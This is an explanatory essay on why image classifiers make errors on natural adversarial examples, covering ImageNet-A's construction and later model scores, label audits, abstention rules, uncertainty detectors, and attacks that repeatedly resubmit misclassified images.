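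NatADiff, the method of Collins and colleagues, produces misclassified images by steering a diffusion model towards the "intersection" of two classes. At each step, one direction $v_y$ leads towards pictures of the true class $y$, and another, $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$, towards pictures that match a prompt naming both $y$ and a wrong class $\tilde y$. The method combines them as

$$(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\,\rho\,v_{y\cap\tilde y},$$

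where $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of each pull and $\mu$, which was 0.2 in the experiments, sets the balance. The gradient of a classifier adds a push towards the wrong label.

The resulting images fool many classifiers. When Collins and colleagues generated images against ResNet-50 and chose a wrong class similar to the true one, nine classifiers (including ResNet-50) misclassified an average of 68.2% of the images. The average was 45.7% when they used the classifier's gradient without steering towards the intersection.

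They also compared the images with ImageNet-A using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ in the features a network extracts. Ordinary photographs had a distance of 94.7 from ImageNet-A.

| Classifier used to generate the images | Random wrong class, gradient only | Random wrong class, NatADiff | Similar wrong class, gradient only | Similar wrong class, NatADiff |
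|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.4 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 95.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 93.3 | 98.9 |
| ViT-H | 95.2 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 96.2 |

Steering brought the images closer to ImageNet-A for all three classifiers when the wrong class was random, but only for ViT-H when it was similar to the true class. Even the ViT-H images from similar classes were no closer to ImageNet-A than ordinary photographs are. Yet similar classes are the most likely to share a true boundary. Two attacks that alter existing photographs without steering towards an intersection also scored 76.8 and 77.9 against ResNet-50, so a close match to ImageNet-A doesn't require images between classes.

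NatADiff is weak evidence about where errors occur naturally, because it is designed to generate images between two classes. The intersection of two classes also isn't necessarily a true class boundary. A picture of a burger beside a banana contains both objects, rather than one object that could be either. If the banana is plainly visible, labeling the picture "banana" isn't clearly wrong.

### Errors far from the other class

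Collins and colleagues' own explanation of natural errors covers some that have nothing to do with ambiguity. A classifier may learn to recognise sharks partly by the sea around them, and then misclassify a shark lying on sand, an unusual background. Anyone who sees the photograph can tell that it shows a shark, so the image can be far from the true class boundary and still be on the wrong side of the model's boundary.

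Many of the errors on ImageNet-A seem to lie far from a class boundary, since the photographs are clear and people rarely confuse the classes. The two-sphere task has no true class boundary, yet accurate networks misclassify some points on the spheres. Kindermans and Staats also found a few errors relatively far from the true boundary, even after training on 66 million curves.

Overlapping labels can't explain an error on an image whose label is certain, because the Bayes classifier would classify that image correctly. But as the curves show, an error close to the true boundary may come from either overlap or incomplete learning. Clear photographs that a network gets wrong are therefore more useful for testing whether better models can remove natural errors.

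## Do photographs that fool one model still fool better ones?

Networks from 2019 misclassified nearly all of the photographs in ImageNet-A. Better networks should make far fewer of these errors if incomplete learning caused them, but should still make most of them if the cause was overlapping labels.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They avoided rare classes such as "snow leopard", vague ones such as "spiral", ones such as "valley" that often form the background of a picture, and ones that are easy to confuse with each other. For each chosen class they downloaded photographs from iNaturalist (a site for pictures of wildlife), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

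They filtered these photographs with two versions of ResNet-50, one of which had extra training on the 200 classes. Each network labelled ten crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded the photograph if any crop got the right label, or if either network gave the right label a probability above 15%. They also kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, because some, such as Persian cats labelled "lynx", were very common. Finally, they picked out clear photographs that showed a single class. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs. The automatic steps left 1,452, of which they kept 80. The full set has 7,500. This way of building a test set, by keeping what a model gets wrong, is called adversarial filtration.

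Classifiers confuse some objects that almost anyone could tell apart. ResNet-50 labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face. A dragonfly was labelled "skunk" because of its black and white colours. Surroundings also cause errors. Classifiers tend to predict "hummingbird" when a picture contains a hummingbird feeder, and "sundial" when it contains a shadow.

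Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 pictures of things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes but that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them. Errors on these pictures are unavoidable because a fixed classifier has to give a label and none of its labels is right. The test therefore measures whether a network is less confident about these pictures than about ordinary ones. A random ranking would score 16.7%, and a large network, ResNeXt-101, scored only 20.5%. A later inspection found that 20% of the pictures did contain an object from one of the 1,000 classes.

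#### The first results

DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, got about 2% of ImageNet-A right. Ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on standard photographs of the same 200 classes.

The training methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried hardly helped. A ResNeXt-50 scored 1.31% after normal training and 2.69% after training on pixel attacks, which also lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.2% to 81.9%. It scored 2.09% after training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, a method meant to stop networks from relying on texture.

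Changing the network's architecture raised accuracy more. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-34 scored 1.9% and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. Adding a component that reweights a network's features using the whole image improved accuracy by about 10% on ImageNet-A, but by less than 1% on ordinary photographs. The best of these networks still misclassified most of the ImageNet-A images.

### Scores since then

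Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report an accuracy of 92.6% in *Perception Encoder*. They trained their network on 5.4 billion captioned images from the web, several thousand times as many as ImageNet's training set contains, and then on 22 million captioned videos. The network classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class and picking the closest match. This is called "zero-shot" classification because the network was never trained to predict ImageNet labels.

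The table gives zero-shot results for this network, two smaller versions of it, and some competitors.

| Network | Parameters (billions) | Captioned training images (billions) | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, small | 0.1 | 10 | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 | 5.4 | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 | 5.4 | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 17.5 | 2 | 83.8% | 87.3% |
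| SigLIP 2, large | 1.1 | 10 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 1.9 | 5.4 | 85.4% | 92.6% |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy rises by 9 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet and by 47 on ImageNet-A. The larger networks do better on ImageNet-A than on the ordinary test set. This can happen because ImageNet-A has 200 dissimilar classes, while the ordinary test set has 1,000, many of them nearly alike.

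Other sources give similar figures. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 85.5% for an image encoder with about a thirtieth of EVA-CLIP's parameters. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 103 publicly available classifiers on 600 photographs from ImageNet-A. Some were zero-shot, and others were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best classified 91.5% correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

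These networks differ from DenseNet-121 in size, training data and training method, so we can't tell from the scores which change removed the errors. Training method probably accounts for some of the improvement. When Bolya and colleagues kept the training images and computing budget fixed and raised the resolution late in training, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on ordinary ImageNet, and average accuracy over six test sets, including ImageNet-A, rose by 1.4 points.

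#### Could the networks have seen the photographs before?

The photographs in ImageNet-A come from public websites, so some may be among the billions of images that the newer networks trained on. A network that has memorised a photograph and its caption can label it correctly without learning anything about similar pictures.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The large Perception Encoder also scores 88.2% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on its images and requires anyone who posts them to keep a border around them, which makes accidental copies in training data less likely. A few points of the ImageNet-A score could still come from memorised photographs.

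### When a correct answer shows that an error was avoidable

A newer model's correct answer doesn't prove that the older model's error was avoidable, because adversarial filtration can make even ambiguous images look solvable. In the earlier handwriting example, the Bayes classifier answers "4" for every ambiguous scrawl, so filtering against it leaves only the scrawls whose writer meant a "9". A classifier that answers "9" for every ambiguous scrawl would score 100% on this filtered set, because the filter removed the identical scrawls labelled "4". But its error rate on the whole source is 7%, compared with 3% for the Bayes classifier.

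To rule this out, we need to know that the images are clear and that the newer model didn't improve on them by losing accuracy on other images. Both seem true of most of ImageNet-A, which has clear photographs and dissimilar classes. On the ordinary ImageNet test set, ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.5% of the images in Guo's measurements, and the large Perception Encoder misclassifies 14.6%.

Another objection is that Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs because ResNet-50 failed on them, so any other network was bound to look better by comparison. This effect appears in Guo's ranking, where ResNet-50 comes last of the 103 classifiers on ImageNet-A, behind even AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012.

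But this effect is far too small to explain the rise to 92.6%. DenseNet-121 wasn't used for the filtering either. If its errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, it should have scored about 90% on ImageNet-A, as it would on ordinary photographs of these classes. It scored 2%, so the networks of that time shared nearly all of these errors. Switching between them gained almost nothing, and the later gains required better networks.

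The large Perception Encoder classifies 92.6% of the 7,500 photographs correctly, or about 6,900. Random guessing among 200 classes would get fewer than 40 right. Even allowing generously for memorised photographs and wrong labels, thousands of ResNet-50's errors were failures of learning, as Stutz and colleagues would expect. Malinin and Gales's argument from overlapping labels can apply only to the remaining errors.

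### The photographs that remain

The large Perception Encoder's answer still differs from the label on about 550 photographs. In some of these cases the answer may be correct and the label wrong, and two audits have tried to estimate how many wrong labels the set contains.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, compared the answers of two very different models, GPT-5.4 and the large SigLIP 2. The two agreed on 3,541 ImageNet-A photographs, and their shared answer contradicted the label in 14.8% of these cases. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, which Volkov and colleagues had relabelled by hand, the shared answer was wrong only 2.6% of the time. They attribute the difference to wrong labels:

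$$(0.1480-0.0257)\times 3541\approx 433 .$$

That is 5.8% of the set. Volkov and colleagues call it a lower bound, assuming the two models behave the same way on both sets. The assumption is questionable here because Hendrycks and colleagues selected these photographs for being hard, and models may share more mistakes on hard photographs.

Guo instead asked one volunteer to judge the labels of 200 photographs. The volunteer found 60 of them unclear and called 14 of the other 140 labels wrong (10%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%). The share of wrong labels among all 200 could be between 7% and 37%, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also judged the photographs, but between them they agreed on only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer rejected.

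If 10% of the labels were wrong, a network that always named the right object could score at most 90%. The best networks score higher, so either fewer than 10% of the labels are wrong, which the interval allows, or the networks repeat some of the wrong labels. They could have learned these from captions containing the same mistakes. Neither audit shows how many of the remaining 550 errors are real.

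#### Errors shared by 66 networks

A larger count by Guo separates wrong labels, pictures with several valid labels and real mistakes by classifiers. It uses the 50,000 images of ImageNet's ordinary test set, which Volkov and colleagues relabelled with the objects that people notice. All 66 classifiers in this count were trained on ImageNet labels, and all got the same 1,892 images wrong. Excluding a few doubtful cases, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11% of the whole test set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed objects from several classes. Only 11% (204 images) showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers could name.

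*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites a finding that accuracy is 10% lower on pictures with several labels than on pictures with one, and that the difference disappears when any valid label counts as correct.

Guo then tested whether stronger networks make these real mistakes too. For 41 of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, two independent relabelling projects agreed that the picture shows only its labelled class. Guo gave these images to 36 other networks, most of them trained on much larger collections. On average they got 25% right, and the best got 49%, although 41 images are too few for precise figures. The result doesn't show whether the errors the best network still made are unavoidable for any classifier or whether a still better network would avoid them.

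### Filtering against newer networks

For any classifier that makes errors, collecting those errors produces a test set on which it scores zero. A new hard set is therefore not evidence that errors are unavoidable. The number of clear, correctly labelled images that a stronger network still gets wrong is more informative.

Guo repeated the ImageNet-A procedure with different networks, using 9,766 ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200 classes. Guo kept an image only if the network got all ten crops wrong and gave the right label a probability of at most 15% on each. The last column follows from the other two.

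| Network used as the filter | Images left | Share with a wrong label | Correctly labelled images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 861 | 14.1% | 740 |
| ResNet-50 | 223 | 24.2% | 169 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 160 | 31.2% | 110 |
| DINOv2 | 82 | 41.5% | 48 |
| BEiT v2, large | 58 | 56.9% | 25 |

Every network misclassifies some correctly labelled images, but the number falls from 740 to 25 as the networks improve, and wrong labels account for a growing share of the apparent errors that remain. A test set filtered against a strong network therefore needs its labels checked much more carefully than one filtered against a weak network. Guo's volunteer found no more wrong labels in ImageNet-A than in ordinary ImageNet, probably because Hendrycks and colleagues checked their photographs by hand.

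ImageNet-Hard, a set from 2023, contains 10,980 images that CLIP, an early network trained on captions, misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops. The best of Guo's 103 networks scored 42.2%, and CLIP came last. But Guo estimates that about 36% of the images have a wrong label. About half of the set comes from the ordinary ImageNet test set, for which Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels are available. On the images in that half that show at least one ImageNet class, correcting the labels raised the best network's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, so more than a third of its answers were still wrong. The gain was small because the correction also removed credit for answers that had matched wrong labels, which largely cancelled out the credit it added for right answers previously marked wrong.

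#### A set for models that answer questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) extends the idea to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It uses pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and similar models matched with each other's captions. ChatGPT wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs, and the benchmark keeps only questions whose answers two people agreed on. Each test item has two photographs and two questions. A model gets credit only if all four answers are right, so it can't succeed by giving the same answer every time.

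| | All four answers right | Single answers right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 55.1% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 26.2% | 75.0% |
| Random guessing | 6.3% | 50.0% |

The set was not filtered against any of the models in the table, so their errors can't result from selecting items that each model had already failed. People answer nearly all the questions correctly, so most of the models' errors aren't due to ambiguous pictures. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the gap to human performance may have narrowed. Within the table, the share of fully correct items already doubles from GPT-4 Vision to o3.

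Many models favour certain answers, such as "yes", and correcting for this can be enough to stop some photographs from fooling them. In a separate test, GPT-4o got all four answers right on 40.5% of items. When the researchers adjusted its threshold for each item so that it gave each possible answer exactly twice, the figure rose to 75.6%. The adjustment relies on the questions coming in balanced groups, so it wouldn't work on a single question. But the improvement shows that GPT-4o had often extracted the relevant information from the photographs and still given the wrong answer.

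## What a system gains by abstaining, looking again or changing

The Bayes error limits a classifier that has to label every image from that image alone. Many real systems have other options. A bank's cheque reader can pass a doubtful digit to a clerk, a camera can take another picture, and engineers can retrain a spam filter overnight. These options let a system avoid some errors that no fixed classifier can, but they take extra time or work.

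### Declining to answer

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs $d$. Declining is then cheaper whenever the best guess's chance of error exceeds $d$. This gives Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow:

$$\text{decline if }\ \max_c p(c\mid x)<1-d,\quad\text{otherwise give the most probable label.}$$

Among all rules that decline the same share of images, Chow's rule has the lowest error rate on the rest. Any other rule answers some images that are riskier than ones it declines, and swapping them would reduce its errors.

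For the two bell curves from earlier, the best label is more certain the farther an image is from the true class boundary, so the rule abstains on every image within some distance of that boundary.

| Declines within this distance | Lowest posterior it accepts | Share of images declined | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answers) | 50% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 24.2% | 8.8% |
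| 1 | 88.1% | 47.7% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 84.0% | 0.8% |

Declining within distance 1 avoids errors on 13.6% of all images but gives up right answers on another 34.1%. This is worthwhile only if declining does little harm compared with an error. Chow's rule chooses this distance when $d=0.119$, and the average loss per image then falls by half, from 0.159 to 0.080. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a home assistant that may have misheard who should receive a text message. It can ask its owner to confirm the name, which does much less harm than sending a private message to the wrong person.

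Abstaining doesn't help if all images are equally risky, because under the rule the system then either classifies all of them or abstains on all of them. This is the case for the earlier source, where every image is "plus" with probability 88.5%.

The band of declined images also protects against small changes. With a band of distance 1 on each side, no change smaller than 2 can turn a "plus" answer into a "minus" answer. If an attacker can change $x$ by up to 0.5 and the original label stays correct, the share of images for which the attacker can force a wrong answer falls from 30.9% to 6.7%. But the attacker can also push images into the band, so a right answer under attack is guaranteed for only 30.9% of images, compared with 69.1% if the classifier never declines.

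### Malinin and Gales's detector

Chow's rule requires the true posterior, but a network only estimates it, and the estimate can give a wrong class high probability, as when ResNet-50 labelled the candle "jack-o'-lantern". Malinin and Gales instead built a detector for unfamiliar inputs using a Prior Network, a type of network they had introduced earlier.

An ordinary network outputs one probability for each label, while a Prior Network outputs a distribution over such sets of probabilities. This imitates a large group of networks that may disagree. The distribution is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each label. The predicted probability of label $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_c$. The larger $\alpha_0$ is, the more closely the imitated networks agree.

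This allows Malinin and Gales to split the uncertainty about a label into two parts. If $\pi$ is one set of probabilities drawn from the distribution and $H$ is entropy, then

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb E[\pi]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[H(\pi)\big]}_{\text{data uncertainty}}+\underbrace{I(y;\pi)}_{\text{distributional uncertainty}} .$$

Data uncertainty comes from overlapping classes and noise, and distributional uncertainty comes from inputs unlike the training data. The last term is the mutual information between the label $y$ and $\pi$, and the detector flags images where it is high. The values below, in bits, are for two classes.

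| Type of image | $\alpha$ for the two labels | Total | Data uncertainty | Distributional uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 101 and 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Between two classes | 51 and 51 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The network predicts 50% for each label in both the second and third rows, but only the unfamiliar image has a high score.

#### Results against pixel attacks

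Malinin and Gales trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as a source of unfamiliar images. One version, the adversarially trained Prior Network, also learned to treat images altered by a simple pixel attack as unfamiliar. They compared it with an ordinary network and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary.

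An attack counted as successful only if it changed the label and escaped detection. Attacks that took ten small steps succeeded more than 90% of the time against both baselines. The highest success rate was 80% against the standard Prior Network and 15% against the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 8.2% of ordinary test images, only slightly more than the ordinary network's 8.0%. Attacks designed to evade the detector also succeeded less often against Prior Networks than against the baselines.

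These figures are harder to interpret because Malinin and Gales set the detector's threshold so that the share of successful attacks equals the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged. A success rate of 15% therefore means the detector also rejects 15% of ordinary images. At 90%, it rejects nearly all ordinary images and lets nearly all attacks through, because the network is more certain about attacked images than about real ones. Malinin and Gales point out that such a detector would work better if it were reversed to flag unusually certain answers.

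All of these attacks changed pixels freely, so the experiments don't test natural adversarial examples. The detector would probably miss many of them, since an image between two familiar classes should have low distributional uncertainty. To catch such an image, a system should use the total entropy. With two classes and accurate probabilities, flagging high entropy is equivalent to Chow's rule. With more classes, the two methods can flag different images. An image split evenly between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, and the best guess is wrong half the time. If one label has a probability of 60% and eight others have 5% each, the entropy is 2.2 bits, although the best guess is wrong only 40% of the time.

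The 2018 detector may have flagged some boundary images by accident. In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales report that their original training loss failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Each training image has only one label, so where classes overlap, the loss trains the network to be certain of one label for some images and of another for similar images. As a result, the network's predicted distribution spreads towards both extremes. On artificial data with three overlapping classes, distributional uncertainty was higher along the boundaries than for unfamiliar inputs.

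Reversing the direction of the KL divergence in the loss fixed this. The network then learns the average of the $\alpha$ values, so with equal numbers of images with targets of (101, 1) and (1, 101), it learns (51, 51), as in the table. The detector's score then behaved as intended on the artificial data, which also means that it ignores class overlap more reliably.

#### A later evaluation

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested how well certainty separates right answers from wrong ones in the corrected Prior Network and three related models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Prior Network scored 92.9 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Under pixel attacks, its score fell to 60.5 for changes with a Euclidean length of 0.2, to 24.9 for a length of 1, and to 3.0 for a length of 4. Part of this drop is automatic, because even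 a random ranking scores lower when fewer answers are right. But the paper also found that none of the models could reliably distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones. In one example, altered pictures of a frog were labelled "deer" or "bird" with about the same certainty as the original, or more.

Some of the models detected weaker, one-step attacks more easily, which agrees with the 2018 results. Kopetzki and colleagues used standard training for these tests, so their results don't contradict the 15% figure for the adversarially trained network. The results do show that a Prior Network isn't a reliable detector without adversarial training.

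Kopetzki and colleagues also argue that a classifier shouldn't aim to abstain on images with meaningless pixel noise, because people still recognise the object and a good classifier should too. This argument doesn't apply to an image that falls between two classes, where people also hesitate.

### Taking another look

Better input lowers the Bayes error itself. Suppose that the system in the bell-curve example can measure the same object twice, with independent random variation each time. The average of the two measurements has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt2$ instead of 1, so the Bayes error falls from 15.9% to

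$$\Phi(-\sqrt2)=7.9\% .$$

With $n$ independent measurements it is $\Phi(-\sqrt n)$, or 2.3% for four and 0.1% for nine.

The system can save effort by measuring an image again only when the first measurement is within distance 1 of the boundary. It then measures 48% of the images twice and still classifies every image, with an overall error rate of 8.4%. That is only half a percentage point higher than the error rate from measuring every image twice.

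This gain depends on the measurements being independent. If their random variations have a correlation of 0.8, as they might in two photographs from almost the same angle, the second lowers the Bayes error only to 14.6%. Running the classifier on the same photograph again doesn't lower it at all. Similarly, if the ink itself is ambiguous, a second scan of a scrawled digit can't show whether the writer meant a "4" or a "9", but the amount written in words on the same cheque might.

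In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) describes an extreme case in which a generator of fake pictures matches the distribution of real ones exactly, which is possible in theory with enough data and computing power. A detector that sees only the picture could then do no better than chance, so the Bayes error would be 50% with equal numbers of real and fake pictures. Cryptographic signatures on real pictures would still help, because they carry information that the picture's content doesn't.

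Extra measurements are less useful if an attacker can influence all of them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) mention that the iPhone X checks both the depth and brightness of a face, and that people have fooled it anyway. They also point out that a self-driving car must cope with stop signs that have blown over. No classifier can read a missing sign, but the car might use a map to find where to stop.

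### Submitting the same error again

The Bayes error is an average over images drawn independently from the data source. An attacker who chooses the images can cause a much higher error rate.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. It works against every defence they surveyed, because all of them had some test error. Many of the defences made the attack easier, because they gained resistance to pixel noise at the expense of higher test error. The attack also takes no expertise. People had fooled a phone app that recognises hot dogs by showing it a granola bar or a traffic cone.

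Goodfellow adds a second step, which is to submit the misclassified image again and again. A fixed classifier gives the same wrong answer every time. If its ordinary error rate is $r$, the attacker needs about $1/r$ attempts to find an error, so over $m$ attempts the error rate is roughly

$$\tilde r=\frac{m-1/r}{m}.$$

If the classifier's ordinary error rate is $r=2\%$ and the attacker has 10,000 attempts, the attacker finds a misclassified image after about 50 tries and can then keep submitting it, so the classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. To keep the error rate under attack, $\tilde r$, at 5%, $r$ would have to be about one in 10,000. Goodfellow expects the Bayes error of many tasks to be well above that, and concludes that no deterministic classifier could be reasonably secure on those tasks.

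A small Bayes error is therefore much more serious under attack than on ordinary images. When the ambiguous scrawls from earlier arrive at random, the Bayes classifier gets 30% of them wrong. But an attacker who knows that one of them was meant as a "9" can submit it every time, and the classifier will always be wrong. This assumes that the right answer is what the writer meant, not the most probable label.

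Goodfellow co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues but disagrees with part of it. The paper recommends lowering the test error and the total volume of inputs that cause errors. He objects that the volume usually doesn't matter, unlike properties such as how easy an error is to find and whether an attacker can repeat it.

#### Randomness and abstention are not enough

A classifier could answer at random according to fixed probabilities, so that it doesn't always repeat a mistake. The attacker can then try each image several times and keep the one the classifier gets wrong most often. If the true label of even one image isn't the classifier's most likely answer, the classifier gets that image wrong at least half the time, so randomness can't reduce the long-run error rate under this attack below about 50%.

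Abstaining makes errors rarer, but an attacker who finds one can still repeat it. In the bell-curve example, the attacker needs about 6 images to find an error if the Bayes classifier always answers, and about 44 if it abstains within distance 1 of the boundary. Once the attacker has found an error, they can repeat it equally well in both cases.

#### What a changing model prevents

Goodfellow proposes that models keep changing after deployment. His simplest example is a classifier that remembers every input and abstains when it sees one again. An attacker can't reuse an error and has to keep finding new ones at the ordinary rate $r$. Against an attacker who tries to repeat errors, this classifier does better than any fixed classifier that makes errors.

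The defence has obvious weaknesses, and Goodfellow offers it only as an illustration. Legitimate users often submit the same input, for example when two recipients of an email both check it for spam. An attacker can also alter a known error slightly. The classifier could reject near-copies too, but it would then reject more legitimate images, particularly around natural adversarial examples, because real images surround them on the manifold. And an attacker with a copy of the model can collect thousands of different errors in advance and submit each one once, which brings the error rate back to 100%.

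A model could instead change in ways that the attacker can't predict. But it stays accurate only if its decision boundary stays near the true class boundary, which limits how much it can vary. Suppose the switching point in the bell-curve example moves at random between $-0.5$ and 0.5. This raises the average error rate by about one percentage point. Of the images that the Bayes classifier gets wrong, 42% are more than 0.5 from the true boundary. The moving classifier always gets these wrong, and it gets the others wrong at least half the time. Goodfellow suggests combining such a model with abstention near the boundary.

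Changing the model also doesn't lower the Bayes error for new images. The model still has only the new image to classify from, and if that image arrives independently of earlier ones, the proof of the minimum error still applies. A changing model can stop an attacker from exploiting the same error repeatedly, but it can't determine what an ambiguous image shows.

A system that can change can correct errors of learning if somebody supplies the right labels. Goodfellow suggests that a model could ask for labels when it receives suspicious inputs. Gilmer and colleagues note that defenders have a large advantage when they can respond after an attack begins, because they can collect the attacker's images and train on them. This works best if the attacker's method doesn't depend on the current model. Otherwise the attacker can adjust to each new version, as spammers do.

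Limiting access also helps, since finding an error takes about $1/r$ attempts. A person trying disguises on a face scanner beside a guard may get only one attempt, while someone uploading fake pictures from anonymous accounts can make thousands.

### A contest without ambiguous pictures

Another option is to restrict the task to images with clear labels. Brown and colleagues proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, a contest in which a classifier has to tell birds from bicycles. The dataset includes a picture only if all its labelers agree that it obviously shows one or the other, so the Bayes error should be close to zero.

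A classifier may answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so it can't abstain on everything, but it may abstain on any picture from an attacker. Attackers have full access to the classifier and may submit any picture, with no limit on how far it differs from a known one. A single picture breaks the defence if all the human judges agree on its label and the classifier gives the other one. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

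Before the main contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two searched for small pixel changes, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. The leaderboard on the project's code page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists these accuracies, with each classifier answering 80% of the time.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Rotation and shift | Pixel attack (SPSA) | Pixel attack (Boundary) |
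|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The improvement from 1.6% to 100% shows that the ordinary network's errors on these clear pictures were avoidable, but the best entry may still make confident errors. The warm-up used only 1,000 pictures for each of two attacks and 100 for the Boundary attack, so an entry with a perfect score could still have failure rates of about 0.3% and 3% respectively. Brown and colleagues also expected some defences to beat these attacks and fail against others, which is why they planned the main contest.

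That contest probably never took place. In April 2020 the organisers were checking the December entry and preparing the launch, according to a note in a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code has not changed since September 2020, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a Good First Issue listing updated in December 2025.
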